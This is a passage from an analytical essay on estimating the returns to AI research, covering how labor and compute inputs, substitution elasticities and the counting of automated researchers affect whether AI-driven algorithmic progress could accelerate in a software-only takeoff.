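| Time since the jump | Input growth | Output growth | Apparent r |
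|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Six months | 1.50 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| One year | 1.50 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Two years | 1.50 | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The returns to research never change in this example. The apparent drop to 0.73 comes entirely from dividing too early.

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the half-life of this adjustment is measured in months when inputs grow as fast as compute has. In the example, output growth closes half the gap in about seven months. If λ and β were both 0.5, r would still be one, but closing half the gap would take about 14 months. The simple ratio may therefore work reasonably well for 2022 to 2025, if growth was fairly steady, but badly for the first half of 2026.

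The calculation also mixes periods, because the ln 3 for output comes from an estimate published in 2024, before the surge in inference. This is one of Cunningham and colleagues' reasons for leaving inference out. Including it would require a new measurement of efficiency growth for 2026. OpenAI's adoption figures can't replace that measurement, since OpenAI cautions that they don't measure research progress on their own.

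### Do spending shares show what each input adds?

The weights are right only if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, which is doubtful because frontier AI companies are growing so fast. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even when a company doesn't choose the cheapest mix, its spending reflects what it believes each input adds. The spending shares are therefore informative, but a company's beliefs can be wrong, and shortages can keep it from acting on them.

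A company's spending shares can match the elasticities even if it spends heavily on research in expectation of future profits. AI companies do spend far more on research than their current profits would justify, which is a common objection to using these shares as weights. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, answer it by separating two decisions. A company first decides how much research to do, taking future profits into account. It then finds the cheapest combination of people and compute for that amount, and only this second decision determines the weights.

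Limits on hiring are a more serious problem. If a company can't find enough good researchers, another dollar of labor would add more research than another dollar of compute, so labor's share of spending understates its weight. In the OpenAI example, r reaches one if the dollar of labor adds 1.6 times as much research as the dollar of compute.

A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. If an additional dollar of compute adds twice as much as an additional dollar of labor, compute's weight rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and r falls to 0.91. Anthropic paid more for short-term compute than for comparable compute under long contracts, which is some evidence of a shortage in 2026. A company willing to pay the higher price presumably values all its compute at that price or more, so a share based on the average price gives compute too little weight. Both shortages can exist at once, and their effects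 then partly cancel.

A company may also pay for inputs before it can use them. Spending now on compute for next year's experiments makes the current compute share too high. For this to bring OpenAI's r up to one, about 38% of its compute spending would have to be for capacity it was not yet using. Hiring ahead of need raises the labor share instead, because new employees draw full pay while still learning the job.

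#### Substitutes or complements

Applying one year's share to several years also assumes that the share stays constant, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly one. When compute gets cheaper relative to labor, its share of spending rises if σ is above one, because companies buy enough extra compute to outweigh the lower price, and falls if σ is below one.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

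In another version, the compute input is the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so its price can rise even while chips get cheaper. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and frontier-scale experiments can't replace each other at all.

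The two estimates of σ imply very different weights on compute. Under the earlier price assumptions, pay rises by 0.46 log points a year relative to the price of compute. Within a year, a compute share of 0.67 would rise to 0.81 if σ is 2.58, or fall to the break-even value of 0.56 if σ is zero.

The second version would also change the index to count frontier-scale experiments. Their number stays the same if research compute and training compute grow at the same rate. With the usual weights, input then grows by only 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 0.28, and r is 3.9. If σ really is close to zero, the extra researchers add little without more experiments, so input growth would be even lower. The estimate of r would then be a poor guide to returns, because it would come from dividing by a number close to zero.

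The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

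#### Measuring the weights directly

For inference compute, Cunningham and colleagues cite a more direct test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that a 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500 in labor. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. If companies see similar results, more inference adds less research than its share of spending implies, and a weight of 5% overstates the fall in r. The evidence is weak, though, because the agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one well-studied task.

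Companies could measure the weights better by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to be expensive. They suggest a cheaper survey that asks research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If managers answered 19%, 41% and 68%, the implied compute weight would be ln 1.41/ln 1.68, or about 0.67. If they answered 33% for compute and still 68% for both, the weight would be about 0.56, enough to move r in the OpenAI example from 0.96 to one. Managers would have to guess quite precisely for the survey to show whether r is above or below one.

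## Does an estimate made while compute was growing still hold when compute is fixed?

In the OpenAI example, the estimate does not hold when compute is fixed. Counting staff gives an r of 1.29, but if research compute stops growing, the value that determines whether progress accelerates is only about 0.32.

OpenAI's staff and compute grew together between 2022 and 2025. In a software-only takeoff, automated labor would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth attributes to staff the progress that came from extra compute, so a forecast based on the result would overstate how much progress more labor would produce with a fixed stock of chips.

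Chan and colleagues warn in their supplementary materials that existing estimates of r come from years of rapid compute growth, and that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly.

### The size of the bias

Suppose research effort E is a Cobb-Douglas mixture of labor L and experiment compute K, with a compute share of s:

E = L^(1−s) × K^s

On a steady growth path, efficiency then grows at

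g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − s) g_L + s g_K]

An analyst who counts only people divides this by g_L and gets

headcount estimate = (λ/β) × [(1 − s) + s × g_K/g_L]

After full automation on a fixed stock of chips, K is constant and L is proportional to A. Putting both into the Jones equation gives

g_A = constant × A^(λ(1−s) − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ(1 − s) is larger than β, which means that

(λ/β) × (1 − s) > 1

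The left side of this condition is the fixed-compute r. In the OpenAI example, λ/β is 0.955 before rounding, so the two values are

headcount estimate = 0.955 × (0.33 + 0.67 × 1.3/0.85) ≈ 1.29

fixed-compute r = 0.955 × 0.33 ≈ 0.32

The headcount estimate is about four times too high for a world with fixed compute. The size of the error depends on compute's weight in research:

| Compute weight | λ/β | Fixed-compute r |
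|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

The headcount estimate is 1.29 in every row because it does not include compute. For the fixed-compute r to exceed one, compute would need a weight below about 16%. Compute's share of research spending is far higher than that at every AI company for which figures exist.

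The fixed-compute r also stays below one under other estimates of growth rates. With a compute weight of 0.67, efficiency would have to grow 33-fold a year for r to reach one. The fastest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year, which gives 0.66. Slower headcount growth raises the fixed-compute r surprisingly little. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only 23% a year, which gives an r of 5.3 when staff is the only input, but only 0.39 when compute is included and held fixed. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, which also leaves experiment compute out of the input, falls to 0.26.

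### Why Ho and Whitfill cut by three instead of four

Ho and Whitfill made the same correction and reduced their estimates by a factor of three. They multiplied λ/β by labor's weight of about one third, which reduces 0.96 to 0.32. An analyst who starts from the headcount estimate must first divide 1.29 by 1.35 to remove the contribution of past compute growth, which gives 0.96. The two corrections together reduce the headcount estimate by a factor of about 4.1.

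They also applied the threefold cut to their publication-based estimates, which lowers the value for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42. This cut is correct if the number of papers grew as fast as the mixture of labor and compute behind them. If the number of papers grew only in line with the number of people, the estimates still include the effect of past compute growth and need a larger cut. In that case, with OpenAI's growth rates and a compute weight of 0.67, the language model estimate would fall from 1.89 to 0.46.

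Forethought reduces its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which has a similar problem. Halving the range amounts to giving labor a weight of one half, but the original range came mostly from counting people. With equal weights and OpenAI's growth rates, the original range should be divided by 2.5, which gives 0.4–1.6.

The correction also reverses the projection by Chan and colleagues that each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. Multiplying their λ of 1.40 by 0.33 gives 0.46, which is well below their β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 46% longer than the one before.

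### Three cases for substitution

The correction so far assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly one, which keeps compute's weight constant however much labor grows. If σ is not one, the weight after automation could be very different.

If σ is above one, plentiful labor can substitute for missing compute. Researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. As labor grows, its weight rises towards 100% and the fixed-compute r approaches the full λ/β, which is 0.96 in the OpenAI example. Since this is below one, easy substitution alone would not produce acceleration, but a small increase in output growth would then be enough to produce it.

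If σ is below one, labor's weight shrinks as labor grows. Research effort approaches a ceiling set by the available compute, and the fixed-compute r tends to zero, so acceleration must eventually stop even if λ/β is high. For example, if λ/β were 4 and σ were 0.83, the fixed-compute r would start at 1.32 but fall below one once labor had grown sevenfold. Whitfill and Wu note one exception, which they consider fairly implausible. If ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, progress would accelerate despite the ceiling, but it would also accelerate with a constant team of human researchers.

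The table below shows what would happen if automation suddenly multiplied research labor by a thousand while compute stayed at its present level. The initial compute weight is 0.67.

| σ | Research effort after the jump | Ceiling on research effort | Long-run fixed-compute r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 170 times higher | None | 0.96 |
| 1 | 9.8 times higher | None | 0.32 |
| 0.83 | 4.1 times higher | 7.4 times the present level | 0 |
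| 0.71 | 2.5 times higher | 2.7 times the present level | 0 |
| 0 | No change | The present level | 0 |

A thousandfold jump in research labor is plausible. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems match such researchers at today's running costs.

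An r below one rules out a speedup that sustains itself, but automation could still cause a large, temporary one. In the middle case, where σ is one, and assuming β is 1, progress would start almost nine times faster than before automation and then slow down. It would return to its old pace after about 14 months. By then, efficiency would have grown 24-fold, compared with less than fourfold without automation.

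### Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, 2.58 and −0.10, come from data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although the stated periods add up to 25.

The estimating equation relates compute per researcher to the relative price of the two inputs:

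ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. The slope of the fitted line is σ. Each company gets its own constant, which removes lasting differences in how productively companies use their inputs. The equation also assumes that AI systems did no research labor during the period.

The wage data are strongest for DeepMind, whose financial statements give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and for OpenAI between 2016 and 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Dividing these costs by headcount gives average pay. The remaining figures are rougher estimates for a mid-level research scientist, based on the assumption that salary is 40% of total pay.

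They based the price of compute on the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, such as Nvidia's A100 for OpenAI in 2022 and its successor, the H100, in 2024. They matched each company to its cloud provider and divided the rent by the amount of computation the chip can perform in an hour. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

The estimate is 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when all research compute is the input. It implies that companies would use about six times as much compute per researcher if the price of compute halved relative to wages.

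The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead. The number a company can afford is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, so the estimating equation becomes

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

where T is training compute. The estimate of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.18 and is effectively zero.

### Why a new compute measure reverses the answer

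Over the period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

Suppose wages stay constant while the price of computation halves, and a company with a constant staff responds by using six times as much research compute. If the input is measured in computations, these purchases imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and labor of about 2.58. Now suppose the company's training runs also became six times larger. Its research compute is still enough for the same number of near-frontier experiments, but each one costs three times as much because it uses six times the computation at half the price. If the input is measured in near-frontier experiments, the same purchases imply a σ of zero, because the ratio of experiments to researchers stayed constant while the price of an experiment tripled.

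The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. The first estimate is relevant if experiments of a fixed size remain informative, and the second if their size has to keep pace with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited evidence points against a software-driven explosion in the second case, and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

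Whitfill and Wu see a strength in each version. The data for total compute are better, but adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if total compute is the correct input. This test isn't decisive, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse when both equations are wrong.

They also repeated the analysis with different samples and prices. Standard errors are in parentheses:

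| Version | σ with all research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

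Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but one of them is not. Changing how compute prices are calculated lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. With a value below one, research effort would have a ceiling in the long run instead of growing without limit. That ceiling would be about 28 times the present level with a compute weight of 0.67, so the practical difference between 0.89 and one would be small for some time.

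### How much can 27 observations show?

Four companies are too few for a reliable standard error. Whitfill and Wu adjust for similarities between observations from the same company, but the usual method needs many more than four groups. Simulating errors in the data raises the standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. The two estimates are still on opposite sides of one, so the choice of compute measure creates more uncertainty than statistical noise does.

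The assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute is weaker. If final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, research used nine times as much compute as training, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. However, the two figures may not define training in the same way.

An error in this ratio biases the estimate of σ only if the ratio changed over time, because the constant in the equation absorbs an error that is the same every year. The assumption also affects the second version differently from the first, because training compute is on the right side of the equation and research compute, assumed to be a third of it, is on the left. This overlap largely explains why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. The estimate of σ therefore depends mostly on how headcount moved with prices.

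Adjustment costs could also distort the result. If a fast-growing company can't recruit and train researchers quickly enough, its compute per researcher rises even if it isn't substituting compute for labor. Bulk discounts on chips cause a related error, because the price companies actually paid for compute may have fallen faster than published rental prices. Both could make compute look like a better substitute for labor than it is. Including the previous year's staff numbers in the equation might correct part of the problem.

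Cause and effect may also be hard to separate. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, companies may both pay them more and buy more compute per person. To limit this problem, Whitfill and Wu used general wages near each company to predict its relative prices. The resulting estimates are in the last row of the table. The predictions work well for the first equation but are borderline for the second.

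Automation would take the inputs far outside the range of the data, which is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. A σ estimated from companies with at most a few thousand employees may not hold for millions of automated researchers. σ could also start above one and fall later, in which case progress could accelerate for a while and then stall.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, makes this objection to estimates from the rest of the economy. One study of American manufacturing plants put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital at 0.7. Davidson calculates that, with equal weights on labor and compute, a σ close to this would limit AI research to about six times its present pace, and a σ of 0.83 to about 30 times. He doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI and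 expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1. Raising compute's weight to 0.67, the OpenAI figure, lowers his limits from six to 2.7 and from 30 to 7.4.

The history of AI research gives a reason to doubt that σ is very low. Since 2012, compute for experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the labor devoted to frontier research by perhaps three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper. But OpenAI spends about two thirds of its research budget on compute.

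The argument is much weaker if the true input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has probably changed far less than the amount of compute, and a company would need more and more compute just to keep that number constant. But this reply implies that, with σ close to zero, a company with OpenAI's chips and researchers who think ten times more slowly would gain nothing from additional compute, because it would already have more experiments than its staff could use. It seems more likely that the company would find some use for the chips, such as running larger experiments or searching automatically through many designs.

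### Could experiments become cheaper?

The fixed-compute correction assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed amount of useful experimentation, but better algorithms might increase that amount. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, it may also halve the compute needed to test ideas on that model, and the same chips could then run twice as many experiments.

In the most favorable case, each doubling of efficiency doubles both the automated workforce and the number of experiments. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, because both inputs grow at the same rate. The ceiling disappears, and the condition for acceleration is again λ/β > 1.

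Whitfill and Wu explain why better algorithms may not let a company run more near-frontier experiments on the same compute. If the company uses those algorithms to train more capable models, rather than to train equally capable models with less compute, each near-frontier experiment needs as much compute as before. The efficiency gains make research compute and training compute go further by the same proportion, so the number of these experiments doesn't change. The company could avoid this by not making its models more capable for a time and using each efficiency gain to run more experiments at the same level.

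Cheaper experiments also raise a question of consistency. If efficiency gains made experiments cheaper in the past, they belong in past input growth, and including them lowers λ/β. Let e be the number of times the cost of an experiment halves when efficiency doubles. With σ at one, the OpenAI example gives:

| e in the past | e after automation | λ/β | Fixed-compute r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
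| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Experiments that need less compute can move r across the threshold only if automation changes e, which measures how quickly that need falls. If e stays the same, the benefit of needing less compute appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out. The condition then depends on how labor's weight times output growth (0.36) compares with the combined growth of labor and compute (1.15).

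Cunningham and colleagues note that much past progress came from algorithms that help most at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study in which algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growing training compute. If so, output growth would slow when compute stopped growing, and even the estimate of 0.32 would be too high.

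The other explanation is that researchers worked on large-scale methods because they expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, much as academic laboratories do today, and might find efficiency gains that the industry overlooked. We can't tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout it. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could help, such as testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones.

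## How should an automated researcher be counted?

An estimate of r applies to automated researchers only if the analyst counts them in the same unit as past research input. If the estimate is based on headcount, the analyst has to enter AI systems into the takeoff model as a number of people. If it is based on an index of labor and compute, the analyst has to enter them as one part of that index.

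A small change to the simple takeoff model turns this rule into a formula. Let m be the number of times research input doubles, in the chosen unit, when algorithmic efficiency doubles and the stock of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to A^m, and the Jones equation gives

g_A = constant × A^(λm − β)

Growth speeds up if λm is larger than β, which means that

r × m > 1

The simple model assumes that m is one, which is why its threshold is r = 1.

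Changing the unit moves r and m in opposite directions. Suppose an analyst counts OpenAI's research teams instead of its staff, and the number of teams grows by 0.60 log points a year because the average team is getting larger. Then r rises from 1.29 to 1.83. If automated teams get larger in the same way, each doubling of automated researchers adds 0.71 doublings of teams, so m is 0.71 and r × m is still 1.29. Combining an r of 1.83, which is based on teams, with an m of one, which is based on individuals, would be a mistake.

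### Which historical measures fit?

The table applies the formula to three measures from the OpenAI example.

| Historical measure | r | m on a fixed stock of chips | r × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.29 | 1, if each copy matches an average past hire | 1.29 |
| Undeflated spending | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Labor-and-compute index | 0.96 | 0.33, if AI does all the labor | 0.32 |

#### Headcount

Headcount is a suitable measure if AI systems resemble the average past hire, including the compute that came with each hire. When the stock of chips is fixed, adding AI systems doesn't add compute, which is why the headcount result is about four times the result for the index.

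A constant difference in quality between copies and employees does not change m. If every copy does half the work of an average employee, the automated workforce is equivalent to half as many employees as there are copies, but it still doubles when efficiency doubles, so m stays at one.

A changing difference does affect m. With Ryan Greenblatt's discount for weaker hires, OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 log points amounts to 0.51 log points of constant-quality labor. Copies of one model don't get worse as their number grows, so a doubling of copies would be worth about 1.66 doublings of the kind of staff OpenAI hired, and r × m would be 1.29 × 1.66, or 2.1. Applying the discount to past input and leaving m at one also gives 2.1. An analyst who applied the discount in both places would get 3.6.

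#### Wage-weighted labor

Wage-weighted labor is a suitable measure if an analyst can place AI systems on the human pay scale. The relevant wage is what a company would pay a person for equally good work, not what it costs to run the system. In the earlier example, where seniors earn $1.5 million and juniors $500,000, an AI system that works at a junior's level counts as a third of a senior.

Wage-weighted labor can rise when AI systems improve as well as when there are more of them. Suppose the number of copies stays the same while their work improves from junior to senior standard. Headcount does not change, but wage-weighted labor triples, which is 1.58 doublings. The value of m is then 1.58 if the improvement took one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, or 0.79 if it took two. For the company that hired mostly seniors, whose wage-weighted r was 1.17, r × m is 1.85 in the first case and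 0.93 in the second.

The pay ratios have to come from before automation, because plentiful AI juniors would push down the pay of human juniors. The gap between junior and senior work would then look larger, although nobody's work had changed. The analyst also has to extrapolate once AI systems do better research than any employee, because no wage exists for work of that quality.

#### Spending

Undeflated spending is unsuitable for counting automated researchers. If a company spends $100 million a year on running AI researchers and a new method halves the compute each one needs, the company can run twice as many for the same $100 million. Its spending has not changed, so m is zero. That makes r × m zero too, so the calculation would rule out acceleration whatever the historical estimate of r was.

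Dividing the budget by the price of chips doesn't help, because that price hasn't changed either. Dividing by human wages doesn't help either. The deflator would have to include the price of a fixed amount of AI research work, which halves when the same chips can do twice as much. If AI labor makes up a third of the budget, the deflator then falls by a third of a halving and deflated spending rises by a third of a doubling, which gives an m of 0.33, as in the index.

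#### The labor-and-compute index

The input index can include automated researchers if it gives AI labor its own weight. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers but not human employees or experiment compute, so m equals AI labor's weight times the number of times AI labor doubles for each doubling of efficiency. If running AI researchers takes 5% of research spending and their supply doubles once for each doubling of efficiency, m is 0.05 and r × m is also about 0.05. If AI systems do all the labor, which accounts for 33% of spending, r × m is 0.32. The same index can therefore describe research before and after full automation, unlike a headcount of employees.

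Cunningham and colleagues include a separate term for AI labor in their index and assume that a unit of research effort produces the same progress regardless of its source. Without that assumption, data on human research could not be used to predict what AI research will achieve.

### More copies or better ones?

The value of m depends on what a company does with its efficiency gains. It can run more copies of the same model or train a better one. Forethought gives GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, as an example of running more copies, and GPT-4 as an example of training a better model. It notes that developers are usually much more excited by better models.

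Copies of a model are easier to count. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the average per run gives 20 million researchers; with a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

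The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than current ones. Forethought considers a less favorable case, in which the first AI systems to match human experts need thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. This would greatly reduce the initial speedup but would not change the threshold, because m depends on how quickly the workforce grows, not on its initial size.

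Chan and colleagues expect efficiency gains, if they continue at their current pace, to expand a fully automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. They cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 100-fold expansion would take between eight months and two years. But some of the fall in price comes from better hardware. One estimate that Tadepalli uses, which excludes hardware improvements, is 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the expansion would take almost four years.

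#### How much is a better model worth?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to express an improvement in models as an equivalent number of additional copies. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural log of training compute. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.

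They then write the supply of AI labor as

N = K × C^γ

where K is the compute that runs AI researchers and C is capability, defined as e raised to the power of the ECI score. The exponent γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3, so one more ECI point increases AI labor by 0.15 to 0.3 log points. Multiplying by 4.5 points and converting to doublings gives

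AI labor doubles 6.5γ ≈ 1 to 2 times for each doubling of efficiency

Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which is the bottom of this range. The top is Tom Davidson's guess that each doubling of efficiency is worth about two doublings of labor.

Cunningham and colleagues' range for γ may be too high. They derived it from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the tradeoff between compute for training models and compute for running them. Tadepalli cites the same study as showing that every one to two orders of magnitude of additional training compute saves roughly one order of magnitude of running compute. At that rate, AI labor would double only 0.5 to 1 times for each doubling of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and combine different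 tasks and generations of models.

With the headcount estimate of 1.29, a rate of 0.5 gives an r × m of 0.65 and a rate of 2 gives 2.6. Uncertainty about the quality of automated researchers can therefore change the result more than the choice between headcount and the labor-and-compute index. But even a rate of 2 would not produce acceleration under the fixed-compute correction. With labor's weight at 0.33, each doubling of efficiency would have to be worth about 3.2 doublings of labor for r × m to reach one.

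A company could also use its efficiency gains to run each copy faster. One person thinking ten times as fast avoids the duplicated work that can occur when ten people work in parallel. If λ was 0.5 for OpenAI's staff, a headcount r of 1.29 implies a β of 0.39. Extra speed with no coordination losses would raise λ to one and r to about 2.6. This is an upper limit, since researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

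Automated researchers are harder to count if they can greatly improve an ability that human organizations could never improve much, such as drawing good conclusions from very few experiments. Hiring records would contain little evidence about the value of that ability, because no company has ever doubled it. The historical r would then be less useful later in a takeoff than early on, when AI systems still work much like a large human staff.

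### What do current takeoff models count?

Chan and colleagues assume the automated workforce is proportional to software quality, whether the gains bring more copies or better models, which sets m to one. For r, they use Ho and Whitfill's publication-based estimates, whose central values range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues describe the input as unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill counted papers. The consistency rule, strictly applied, would require estimating how many papers the AI workforce would write.

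Compute creates a larger mismatch. Chan and colleagues explain in a note that they consider increases in labor alone, which makes r lower than if labor, data and compute all increased. Considering labor alone is correct if the stock of chips is fixed. In the OpenAI example, adding only labor gives 0.32, while adding labor and compute gives 0.96.

But their numbers come from years when compute was also growing, and leaving compute out of a historical estimate instead raises r, from 0.96 to 1.29. "Labor-only returns" can therefore refer to either 0.32 or 1.29. The note describes the lower quantity, and the publication-based estimates are of the higher kind.

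Chan and colleagues acknowledge an upward bias and illustrate it with the transformer, which brings large gains when training compute is high but small ones when it is low. This bias is in measured output, because part of what looks like better software may depend on larger training runs. Omitting experiment compute from research input is a separate source of bias, and the fixed-compute correction removes only the bias from that omission.

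#### Forethought's adjustments

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 estimate of 1.2 and Forethought's range both start from a computer-vision figure of 1.4. Forethought raised that figure by up to a factor of two for improvements made after the main training run and perhaps by another factor of two for better capabilities, and lowered it by about half for fixed compute.

The increase for capabilities is an adjustment to m, because it describes how much research a better model can do. The increase for later improvements belongs in output growth. Keeping them separate prevents double counting, which can happen when measured output already includes the value of better models and an analyst also gives those models extra weight as researchers.

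Applying all three adjustments in full would raise 1.4 to 2.8. Davidson and Houlden's lower figure therefore implies smaller increases, larger reductions, or both. Although their figure is close to the original 1.4, this does not mean the adjustments are small.

#### Tadepalli's researcher-equivalents

Tadepalli counts AI labor task by task, in researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent of compute replaces one human researcher on any task that AI can do. Compute in this model is used only to run AI researchers, so the matching historical input is growth in human research labor, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 log points.

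Doing a task better counts as greater efficiency, even if the model costs the same to run. Capability means only the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. More copies and better work are therefore interchangeable on tasks the model can do, but adding copies doesn't enable it to do other tasks.

This limits how much additional copies add to research output before full automation. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and a company has ten researcher-equivalents of compute for every human researcher. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, research output is 4.3 times what the humans would produce alone, not 11 times. Even with unlimited compute, it would be only 5.9 times as high, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

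Acceleration in this model therefore requires two returns to exceed one. The first is the efficiency return, which is the 1.07 from earlier sections. The second is the capability return, which measures how quickly the limit set by human-only tasks rises as research input grows. Tadepalli's central estimate of it is 3.45. That estimate relies on growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and on an assumption about how research work is divided between short and long tasks. Both returns are calculated by dividing by growth in research labor, so changing the input measure changes both.

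Tadepalli's uncertainty analysis allows input growth of up to 1.15, the rate for staff and experiment compute together. That rate gives an efficiency return of 0.80, which is consistent with neither version of the model. If experiment compute counts as a past input, it must also count after automation, when it stops growing, and the return is then 0.26. If it doesn't count, the growth rate should be the one for labor.

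According to Tadepalli, the AI Futures Project's 2025 takeoff forecast, part of *AI 2027*, measures research in a single efficiency unit, as do Forethought's models. The forecast gives superhuman research taste a prominent role. Headcount can't easily represent a system that chooses better experiments than any person would. In Tadepalli's model, such a system would count only as more efficient at the task of choosing experiments.

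### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues' condition applies before full automation as well as after it. Acceleration requires

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is r, and the other two terms, both elasticities, multiply to give m. The calibration sets r to one and the effect of efficiency on capability to 6.5, so the remaining term, the effect of capability on research effort, must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

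If r is one and an additional ECI point adds 0.15 log points of research effort, that effort eventually adds 0.15 log points of algorithmic efficiency. At 6.5 ECI points per log point, this gives one more ECI point, so each improvement leads to another of the same size. If an ECI point adds less research effort, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research about 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead look at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold increase in productivity, and

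ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. This corresponds to an m of about 0.56. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold.

Several considerations suggest that the 9% is too high:

- The fourfold gain is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.
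- Faster employees are only part of research effort. If labor has a weight of 0.33 and experiment compute does not change, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises research effort by about 3% per point.
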